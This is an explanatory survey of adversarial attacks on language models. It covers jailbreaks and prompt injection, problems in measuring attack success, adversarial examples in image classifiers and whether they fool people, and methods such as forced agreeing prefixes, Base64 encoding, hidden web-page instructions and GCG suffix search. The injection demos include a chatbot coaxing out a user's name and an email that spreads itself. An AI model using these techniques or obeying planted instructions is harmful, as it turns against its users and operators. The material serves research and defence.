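# Adversarial attacks on large language models: how they work, how they transfer, and how they compare with the manipulation of people

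## What counts as an adversarial attack on a language model

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An adversarial attack on a language model is an input that someone deliberately designs to make the model behave in a way its developers tried to prevent. The attacker may want instructions that the model normally refuses to give, or may want someone else's email assistant to forward private messages. The attack consists of text, or sometimes an image or a recording, that the model takes in as ordinary input, so the attacker doesn't have to break into a computer. Research on these attacks grew out of earlier work on image classifiers, which can be fooled by small changes to a picture, and borrows much of its vocabulary from that work.

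### One sequence of tokens

A chat model operates on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, half of a rare one or a punctuation mark. Software cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model takes the whole list of numbers and computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the list and runs the model again, repeating the process for each token of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token. At higher settings, it picks unlikely tokens more often, so the same question can produce different answers.

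A language model receives a conversation between several parties as a single sequence of tokens. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), a developer's account of its own model, describes how a chat template encodes several strings into this sequence, and the developer has to choose how to mark speakers and separators. The usual markers are special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure rather than linguistic content. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives a typical example in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The sequence opens with a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which here tell the model to be a concise financial assistant. It also contains a user's question about a company's income, the model's answer, a follow-up question, and passages from two documents that the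 software has fetched.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the order of authority that developers intend the markers to establish: the system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat material from a tool, such as a web page, as information and never as instructions. But a marker is just another token in the model's input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with databases. A well-written database program keeps whatever a customer types separate from its commands, so the database engine cannot run it as one. A language model has no such separation. Developers train models to give marked-off text less authority, but this only changes how likely a model is to follow instructions in that text. David C thinks it quite possible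 that engineers will never fully close this gap for language models, though they did for databases.

### What refusal training adds

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across enormous quantities of internet text. It can then continue a recipe, a legal brief or instructions for something dangerous, because the data contains all of these. Developers then train the model further, in steps that NIST outlines. They give it examples of good answers. They also ask people to compare answers, train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and adjust the chat model until the second model scores its answers highly. Refusal training is the part of this process that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. When the examples and comparisons favour refusing a type of request, the tokens that begin a refusal become very likely after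 requests of that type.

This procedure does not reliably delete what the model learned earlier, and NIST notes that attackers can try to recover or re-enable it. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency that is strong for requests resembling the training examples but can be much weaker for requests in an unusual form that the model can still process.

An experiment by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), reported in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, shows this tendency. They sent 50 harmful requests, without any trickery, to Llama 2-7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. Asked once, the model refused all 50. The researchers then sent each request 100 times, with identical wording and at an ordinary temperature. For half of the requests, a second language model acting as judge found at least one harmful answer. A rough check by hand put the share at about 42%. The researchers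 call this "probabilistic suppression", but offer it only as a hypothesis, because repeated sampling also produces garbled answers that a judge may misread. Results from one small, old model don't establish the rate for current ones. Many services also run a safety classifier, a separate model that can block requests or answers, so even an accurate rate for the model would not be the rate for the product.

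### Who attacks whom

A jailbreak is an attack in which the user gets the model to answer a request that its training or the operator's instructions should have led it to refuse. For example, a museum might instruct its quiz bot to keep the answers secret. A visitor then asks for a short story in which the quizmaster whispers the answer to a friend, and the bot writes the story with the real answer in it.

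In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who never talks to the model. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a document, and the model follows them. Suppose an online shop has a bot that summarises customer reviews, and a seller plants a review telling the bot to praise the seller's kettle. A shopper who asks the bot which kettle to buy then gets the planted recommendation. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV for the recruiter's software to find.

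Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who gets hurt. The person typing a jailbreak wants the result, whereas the user is often the victim of an injection, as NIST observes. The harm from an injection grows when the model is an agent, meaning that it can use tools to do things such as buy goods or send messages. People use the terms inconsistently. Willison (2024), a programmer who did much to popularise the term prompt injection, complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. NIST has a category of "direct" prompt injection, for a user who overrides the system prompt, and its "indirect" category covers the kettle review. An attack can also be both, since a planted document may contain a jailbreak.

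Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might ignore the planted line. The model may have learned in training to treat everything from a tool as data, in which case the wording of the line makes no difference. Or the line may resemble attacks in the training data, in which case a new wording might work. They think the evidence shows that current defences depend mostly on this resemblance.

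### What the attacker knows and may do

A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output probabilities. Anyone who downloads an open model has this access. A black-box attacker can only send text and read the answers, like any customer of a commercial service. NIST also describes grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights. White-box tests give developers an idea of the worst case, but black-box attacks are more practical.

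The distinction between white-box and black-box attacks is not strict, because an attacker who can't inspect the target model can prepare the attack on a surrogate, a model they can inspect. If the attack then succeeds on the target, it has transferred. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), lists 34 jailbreak methods. Six need full access to the target, three combine black-box access with a surrogate, and the other 25 only need to send text and read the replies.

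Attackers also differ in how much they can interact with the model. Some get a single attempt, as when an agent visits a planted web page once. Others may send thousands of variants and keep whichever works, perhaps using a second language model to write them. An attacker may also hold a long conversation in which each message looks innocent and the harmful request emerges gradually. Operators can make repeated attempts harder by capping the number of queries or banning accounts. Some attackers want one answer, while others want a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain and so only has to be found once.

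### Attack success rate and its units

The standard measure is the attack success rate, defined as either the share of attempts that work or the share of harmful requests on which an attack works. This ambiguity is a problem because the two definitions can give different rates for the same attack.

An attack's measured success rate depends on how many tries it gets at each request. If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that ten tries all fail is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so an attack given ten tries at each of 100 requests succeeds at least once on about 40 of them. In general, with chance *p* per try and *K* tries, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. About 50 of the thousand individual tries succeed, so one researcher can report a success rate of 5% and another 40% from the same data.

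Real requests are not equally hard, and that changes the sum. An average of 5% per try fits quite different situations:

| How the 5% spreads over 100 requests | Successes in 1,000 tries | Requests with at least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 5% chance per try | about 50 | about 40 |
| Ten requests have a 50% chance, the rest none | about 50 | about 10 |
| Five requests always succeed, the rest never | 50 | 5 |

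Converting one kind of rate into the other therefore requires knowing how the chance of success varies from request to request. Researchers nevertheless report both kinds under the same name. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three formulas: the average over all tries, the share of requests on which any of *N* tries works, and the share on which any of several variants of the attack works. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) counts individual responses and interprets the result alongside the same system's rate of unsafe answers without an attack.

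Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another scored 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the other had only one. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

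Chouldechova and colleagues also tested plain repetition. They sent Llama 2-7B 160 requests, unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model and requests, the best method had scored 88% with about 50 tries per request. The 83% figure overstates the danger because the set includes questions that hardly any policy would forbid, such as one asking for tips on adult dating apps. The two studies also used different judges. The result is still a strong reason to compare any jailbreak that gets 50 tries with 50 plain repetitions.

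### Who judges the answer

A person or a program has to decide whether an answer counts as a successful attack. Xu and colleagues count an answer as a success if it fulfils the intent of the original request, rather than the attacker's rewritten version, because the rewriting may have changed the request beyond recognition. Researchers use human readers, lists of refusal phrases, trained classifiers or a second language model with written criteria, and this choice can affect the measured success rate more than any other factor.

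Nguyen and colleagues tested an old attack on three models, with 50 requests each. The attack translates requests into languages that are rare in training data. A program that counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success put the attack's success rate at 96.0%. A trained classifier put it at 62.7%, and a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing put it at 2.7%. The researchers read the final answers from one of the three models and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping.

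A judge can make one of two equally safe systems look safer, even when it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that each fail on half of the attacks, and a judge that is right 80% of the time about each. If the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured failure rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the second system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%.

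### The human counterpart

Attackers also use words against people. In conversational fraud, an attacker gets a person to hand over money, access or information by talking or writing to them under false pretences. For example, a caller may say he is from the bank, or an email may appear to come from the finance director. The target then does the damage, using powers it legitimately holds. Security engineers call a privileged program a confused deputy when someone with fewer rights steers it into using its rights on their behalf. David C thinks language models are "inherently confusable" deputies, and a clerk who wires money to an impostor is roughly a confused deputy too.

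It is unclear whether language models and people share the same kind of weakness. If both give in to the same approaches for related reasons, then what is known about fraud should help protect models, and tests on models might reveal something about people. If a model gives in mainly because instructions and data share one sequence of tokens, the similarity may be limited to the wording of the messages. Attempts on models and people are also hard to compare. A chat model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last, so an attacker can try the same approach a thousand times on what is in effect a fresh target, whereas a person remembers earlier attempts. The closest human equivalent is to try the approach once on each of a thousand people, but they differ from one another in ways that a thousand runs of one model do not.

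## 2013 to 2023: small changes that fool classifiers, and whether they fool people

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and outputs a score for each possible category, such as "school bus" or "ostrich". By 2013 the best classifiers were deep neural networks, which compute these scores through many layers of weighted sums. They did well on new photographs, but *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes too small to see could alter their answers, contrary to what researchers had generally assumed.

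Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change *r* to a correctly classified picture *x* that would make a network *f* give a wrong label *l* of their choosing. The changed picture had to satisfy *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel still in its permitted range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method. For every picture they tried, on every network, they found a change that was hard to see. AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, labelled a whole set of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich" after such changes. The researchers introduced the term adversarial example, which now covers any ordinary input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong.

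The direction of the change mattered much more than its size. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Changes designed to fool the network averaged about 0.06 and reduced accuracy to zero.

Some of the altered pictures also fooled networks that had not been used to make them, and did so more often when the changes were larger or the networks shared more training data. Szegedy and colleagues measured this by splitting 60,000 training digits into two halves and training networks on each half separately. When they took the smallest changes that fooled one network and tested them on a network trained on the other half, it got 5 to 8% of the pictures wrong, compared with 2 to 3% for random noise of similar size. When the researchers enlarged the changes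 to an average of 0.1, the error rate rose to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of that size still caused errors on fewer than 3%. Between two networks of different shapes trained on the same half, the enlarged changes transferred at least 96% of the time.

### How small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare inputs scattered densely among ordinary ones, as the rational numbers are among the reals. This makes transfer puzzling, because two separately trained networks have no obvious reason to fail on the same rare inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler cause that applies even to linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results.

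Suppose such a classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker adds 0.01 to each input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from each input with a negative weight. Each change raises the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so together they raise it by 1.0. If the attacker raised or lowered each input at random, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically move by only about 0.03. In general, with *n* inputs, weights of average size *m* and a change of ε to each input, the attacker can move the score by ε*mn*. A picture with more pixels therefore allows a bigger total shift without a bigger change to any one pixel.

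Deep networks aren't linear, but engineers build them largely from linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the network as if it were linear near a given picture. This gave them the fast gradient sign method, which computes the whole change in one step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights and *J* the cost, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter would raise or lower the cost. The sign function keeps only the direction, and ε sets how much each pixel changes. In the best-known example, a change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, made a network classify a panda as a gibbon.

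With changes of 0.25 per pixel, the method made a simple linear classifier misread 99.9% of test digits. A deeper network misread 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can easily see changes of that size but can still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained the deeper network on both ordinary digits and fresh adversarial examples, a procedure called adversarial training. Its error rate on adversarial examples fell to 17.9%.

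The linear explanation also helps explain transfer. A change only has to point in roughly the right direction to increase a network's error, and networks that learn the same task from similar data should end up with similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial examples for a deep network and giving them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A much less linear model gave the same wrong digit as the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour was a major cause of transfer but did not explain all of it.

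Later evidence counts against the strict form of this explanation. These networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the strict form assumes that a picture and its altered version lie on effectively the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from one to the other crosses many pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. The loss could still rise fairly steadily across them, so a looser version of the explanation may survive. The fast gradient sign method works whether or not the explanation holds.

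### Attacking a model through its answers

The fast gradient sign method needs white-box access. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, avoided this requirement by training a surrogate model on the target's outputs. Their targets were digit classifiers they had created themselves using automated training services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google. MetaMind did not disclose its model's design or weights, so this was a fair blind test, but none of the classifiers was a product that people relied on.

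Papernot and colleagues began the attack by sending 150 pictures of digits to the MetaMind model and training a small network of their own to give the same answers. They then used the gradients of this surrogate to shift each picture in the direction that changed the surrogate's answer fastest, had the target label the new pictures, and retrained the surrogate. Each round doubled the collection. The purpose was to concentrate the queries near the boundaries between categories, since an attacker needs to know where the target's answer changes more than they need a surrogate that reads digits accurately. After six rounds the surrogate read only 81% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with about 95% for the target, but the target still misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made using the surrogate.

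The researchers repeated the attack starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, so the surrogate used none of the standard collection on which the target had trained. This time 78.72% of the examples transferred. Against the Amazon and Google models, examples made with a simple linear surrogate trained with 800 queries transferred at rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. Each of these rates is the share of altered pictures that the target classified as any wrong digit. The alterations were large, at 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes the same strategy working even when the surrogate and the target are different types of model.

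Surrogates also helped attackers get past some defences. One defence against the fast gradient sign method is to train a network so that its gradients almost vanish near ordinary inputs, which leaves the attacker without a direction to follow. Papernot and colleagues found that this protected a network from direct attack but not from examples made on a surrogate, whose gradients were intact. Adversarial training worked better if it used large enough changes. After training on changes of 0.3, the target misclassified only 1.31% of surrogate-made examples with changes of that size, but 10.30% of those with changes of 0.4.

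### Real patterns that people do not see

Similar weights explain transfer only if something causes separately trained networks to learn similar weights in the directions that attackers exploit. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the data causes this. Ordinary pictures contain patterns that predict the right label but that people don't notice and a small change can reverse. Networks are trained only for accuracy, so they use these patterns along with features people recognize, such as ears and tails.

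They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. In a task with two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to every picture. On this account, an adversarial example reverses features that are useful but not robust and leaves the visible ones almost unchanged.

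To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looked wrong to a person. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, altered it slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They then trained a new network on thousands of such pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They chose the new labels at random in one version of the experiment and by a fixed rule in the other, such as relabelling all dogs as cats. They used two standard collections of photographs: CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and a restricted version of ImageNet.

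| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. The result under the fixed rule is more striking because the visible features were misleading. A network that had learned to call anything dog-shaped a cat would have failed on real dogs. Whatever the new networks learned from the tiny alterations must also exist in ordinary photographs. In a reverse experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a network with considerable resistance to attack.

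If this account is right, and two networks fall for the same examples because they use the same fragile features, then the designs that learn most from the relabelled pictures should also be fooled most often by examples made on the original network. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs and found this pattern. Five is a small sample, but the results could have contradicted the account.

Ilyas and colleagues point out two exceptions themselves. Gabriel Goh found that a little visible information leaks into the randomly relabelled set, which accounts for a small part of the accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary pictures. Fragile features are therefore a good explanation of the adversarial examples that transfer, but they aren't the only source of adversarial examples. *Adversarial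 Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), despite its title, says the account explains transfer well.

It is less clear why people miss these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that human eyesight may be too coarse, or that people can't take in a pattern spread thinly over a whole image. In some cases the pattern may be hidden by noise. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes averaging the changes that many networks produce for the same picture. Each change looks like static on its own, but in one example the average contained recognisable frog shapes.

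### Short triggers for text models

All these attacks compute a new change for each picture. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single faint pattern that makes a network misclassify most photographs it is added to. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, produced the equivalent for language: short, often nonsensical strings of tokens, called universal triggers, that push a model towards a chosen answer whatever text they accompany. These were among the first strings to mislead text models on many inputs.

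Text is harder to attack this way because an attacker can make a pixel 1% brighter but can't move a word 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". But the model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the attacker can compute gradients for those. Wallace and colleagues started with a repeated filler word and used the gradients to estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, how much swapping it in would help the attack. They tried the most promising candidates on a batch of texts, kept the best and repeated.

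A three-word trigger cut the accuracy of a model that judged whether film reviews were favourable from 86.2% to 29.1% on favourable reviews. Other models judged whether one sentence followed from another. For pairs where it did, adding a single word cut accuracy from about 90% to below 2% on three models, including one that the researchers had left out of the search. They also attacked GPT-2, an early text generator without refusal training. A six-token trigger led its smallest version to produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples, and the same trigger did so in 58% of samples from a version three times the size.

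Transfer was less consistent in reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by picking text from a paragraph. Triggers made the model they were built on choose the attacker's answer 32 to 48% of the time, depending on the type of question. On three other models, the rate ranged from 4% to 50%. Searching against two models at once improved most of the transfer rates. Deleting some tokens made the triggers weaker on the original model but sometimes stronger on another, which suggests that parts of the string exploited peculiarities of the original model.

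The sentence-pair triggers fit the fragile-features account fairly well. The most effective words appeared mainly in training sentences labelled as contradictions. The models had learned a real regularity in the dataset, but one that is a poor guide to whether one sentence follows from another. People can see this regularity once someone points it out, unlike the patterns in the images. Such associations explained only part of the reading comprehension results, and they did not explain why the nonsensical GPT-2 trigger worked. The models for each task had also learned from the same dataset, which makes transfer easier. Researchers later used this kind of search to attack chat models and tested how far the results transferred between them.

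### The same kinds of image shown to people

If adversarial examples contain real information about the wrong category, they might also influence people. Nobody can compute the gradients of a human brain, so experimenters have to treat people as black-box targets and test whether examples made on surrogate models transfer to them.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, gave each of ten surrogate networks an extra layer that blurred the picture away from its centre, as the human eye does. They then altered photographs so that the networks would mistake a cat for a dog, a spider for a snake or broccoli for cabbage, and vice versa. The changes, up to 32 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, were large enough to notice. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random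 patterns, and pressed one of two buttons to say what it was.

People might do worse on altered pictures simply because the alterations make them harder to recognise. The researchers controlled for this in two ways. They turned the alteration upside down on some pictures, which should make them just as hard to recognise without favouring the wrong category. Other pictures showed something that was neither of the two options, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" in a session about cats and dogs. Both possible answers were then wrong, so the researchers could test whether the alteration influenced which one people chose.

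For all three pairs of categories, people chose the category the alteration aimed at more often than the 50% expected by chance. They were also less accurate on these pictures than on clean ones or ones with the upside-down alteration. But if each person is counted once for every pair of categories they worked on, accuracy was lower with the proper alteration than with the upside-down one in only 61 of 91 cases. In the other 30, it was the same or higher. The same kinds of altered picture fooled two networks outside the original ten between 57% and 89% of the time.

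The pull towards the intended category was statistically clear only when people answered quickly, and people with unlimited time generally identified the pictures correctly. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain has many feedback connections that the networks lack, and these may correct the error given enough time. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable to images designed for them, but images made using networks without feedback don't transfer to them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also tested split-second judgements about what is in a picture, which have little in common with decisions to trust a caller or send money.

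Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could guess an image classifier's mistakes. In the first experiment, 200 people looked at 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet had classified as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each pattern, they chose between the network's label and the label of another pattern, picked at random. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a harder version with all 48 labels to choose from, the network's label was among the five most popular human choices for 63% of the patterns, compared with 10.4% by chance. Another experiment used handwritten digits that a network had misclassified, and asked people which wrong label the network had given each digit. In that experiment, 89% of participants did better than chance.

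That last figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it counts a participant who barely beat chance the same as one who always agreed with the machine. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, a reply based on further experiments, attributes much of the agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the limited choice of labels. For example, an orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than like most other things. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images, the labels on offer and similar factors, agreement fell to near chance. Participants were also guessing what a machine would say, which differs from being fooled themselves. In their discussion, Zhou and Firestone claim only that people and machines prioritise, or can prioritise, some of the same features.

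Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested again whether the images affect people directly, this time with subtler changes and no time limit. They found that the images still influenced human judgements. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), two members of the team, describe this in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* as an effect on perception in controlled tests. The finding weakens the idea that having time to look protects people completely. The effect is still much milder than in machines, which may go from correctly labelling an elephant to confidently calling it a clock. Veerabadran and colleagues remark that a person might well dismiss the same alteration as a harmless flaw in the picture.

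Both studies of direct influence used images optimised to fool networks, so they measured how well attacks on machines transfer to people. An attack optimised on people's responses might work better, and later experimenters came closer to building one when they trained algorithms to steer human choices.

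## 2022 to 2024: from handwritten jailbreaks to automated search

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its users began sharing prompts that got around its refusals. Many of these prompts used role-play, asking the chatbot to play a character with no rules, describing a hypothetical situation in which the rules did not apply, or announcing that the chatbot was now in a special mode for developers. Other users disguised the request by replacing sensitive words with synonyms, splitting words into pieces, translating the request or writing it in a simple code. People posted their prompts on social media and on a website where visitors could vote for the best ones. These were black-box attacks, because the attackers saw only the chatbot's answers, and they required no knowledge of machine learning.

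### Two weaknesses in refusal training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that these tricks exploit two weaknesses in how developers train chat models. One, which they call competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary use, but an attacker can write a request that sets refusing against the other two. For example, the attacker may tell the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, agreeing phrase. That instruction is harmless in itself, so training discourages the model from refusing it. Once the model has written the phrase, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation, because people who agree enthusiastically seldom decline in the next sentence. A related trick forbids the model to use the words it normally refuses with.

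Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the key part of each trick and leaving the rest alone. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' safety tests. When they asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to begin with an agreeing phrase, it gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests. When they replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, the rate fell to 6%. When they told the model not to use words of refusal, it gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests. When they reversed those instructions to encourage apologies, it gave none. The counts are small (7 against 2, and 8 against 0), but in both comparisons the original trick produced more harmful answers than the altered version.

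The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers a huge variety of text, while refusal training uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples, so a model can understand some kinds of request that it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned the encoding during pre-training, and it gave harmful answers to 34% of requests in their main Base64 test. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, did so for only 3%, mainly because it couldn't decode the text. It was more vulnerable to role-play, however, and the most effective role-play prompt from the voting website worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 75% of requests to GPT-4.

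The same role-play prompt never worked on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic seems to have trained against role-play attacks. Claude also refused a harmless question in the same format, so it had probably learned to reject the format itself. But attacks that combined several simple tricks worked on up to 94% of 32 requests to GPT-4 and 84% of the same requests to Claude, and on similar shares of 317 new requests. For each of the original 32, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded against each model. The researchers labelled the answers by hand but didn't score them for accuracy.

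Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve either problem. Larger models can read more codes and follow more complicated instructions, so refusal training has to cover more kinds of prompt. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their evidence is indirect, since they could not inspect the weights or training data of GPT-4 or Claude. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two weaknesses as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for the failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists individually, on the theory that the combination is further from anything in the model's refusal training.

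### Instructions planted in web pages

All these attacks are jailbreaks, which the user writes. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) demonstrated prompt injection by third parties in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built a chat application on GPT-4 with imitation tools for searching, for reading and sending email, and for storing notes. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search chatbot, which could read the page the user had open in the Edge browser. They hid instructions in parts of a page's code that the browser doesn't display.

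In one test, the hidden text instructed Bing Chat to find out the user's name and to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but suggested no tactics. A researcher playing a journalist asked about the weather, and after answering, the chatbot asked about his plans, then his job, and then whether he wrote under his real name. Later it urged him to follow a link to an exclusive community, drawing on an article he had shared to describe it. In the imitation email application, a planted message got the model to forward it to everyone in the user's address book, so that it could spread to other people's assistants. Another planted text got the model to save part of the attack in its notes, and when the model read them in a new session, it resumed the planted behaviour.

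Bing Chat's input filter at the time ended the session if a user typed a known jailbreak prompt, but it allowed the same kind of text from a web page. In most of the tests, the model kept following the planted instructions for the rest of the conversation. Greshake and colleagues report demonstrations without success rates, so their results show these attacks were possible but not how often they would work. One attack, on a code-completion tool, became much less effective when they embedded it in a larger project.

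Refusal training does little to prevent many of these attacks, because it teaches a model to recognise harmful requests but not whose requests to follow. The model's mistake in the test was taking instructions from a web page. Asking for a person's name is harmless, so a model that refuses every dangerous request might still do it.

### Searching for a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues automated the idea of an agreeing first phrase in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published in July 2023. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds an adversarial suffix of 20 tokens, which often looks like nonsense. A computer search chooses the tokens so that the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing and restating the request.

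Let *x* be the whole input, including the suffix, and let *t*₁, …, *t*ₕ be the tokens of the agreeing phrase. The search tries to minimise the loss

*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*t*₁, …, *t*ₕ | *x*)

where *p* is the probability that the model produces the phrase, obtained by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens one after another. A lower loss means a more likely phrase. Zou and colleagues found that a model that has begun to agree usually goes on to answer.

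They chose a target longer than a single word but shorter than a complete answer. A complete harmful answer would tie the search to one wording and one request, although many other answers would serve the attacker equally well. A single word such as "Sure" would be too easy to obtain, because a suffix could elicit it by changing the subject and asking for a joke. Restating the request in the target phrase keeps the model on the topic.

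The simplest search would test every possible change to one token of the suffix, keep the best and start again. The open models that Zou and colleagues attacked have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps, and the model would have to process each of them at every step. There are about 10⁹⁰ complete suffixes, far too many to test.

Gradients can narrow the search, even though a token, unlike a pixel, can't change by a small amount. The software represents the token at each position as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a one for the current token and zeros for all the others. The gradient *g* measures how the loss would respond to a slight change in each number. Swapping token *a* for token *b* changes *a*'s entry from one to zero and *b*'s from zero to one, so the estimated change in the loss is *g_b* − *g_a*. This estimate assumes that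 the loss changes at a constant rate throughout the swap, which is often false. Attackers can use the gradient to choose which swaps to test, but it can't reliably identify the best one.

GCG uses the gradient to shortlist 256 tokens for each of the 20 positions, which gives 5,120 candidate swaps. It picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. This takes less than a thousandth of the work of testing all 640,000 possible swaps. After 500 steps, the search has tested about 256,000 suffixes. Most of GCG's components already existed, and Wallace and colleagues had used gradients in a similar way in 2019. The closest earlier method, AutoPrompt, picked one position at each step and compared swaps only there, while GCG compares them across the whole suffix. On Llama 2-7B, with the same amount of computation, this change raised the success rate on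 new requests from 35% to 84%.

A suffix tuned to one request may depend on the wording of that request. To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 requests and searched for a suffix that lowered the total. They began with one request and added the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. The resulting suffix worked on 98 of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and on 84 of 100 to Llama 2-7B. Separate searches for each of 100 requests to Llama 2-7B succeeded only 56 times. Zou and colleagues also included losses from several models in the total, because a suffix that works on all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one.

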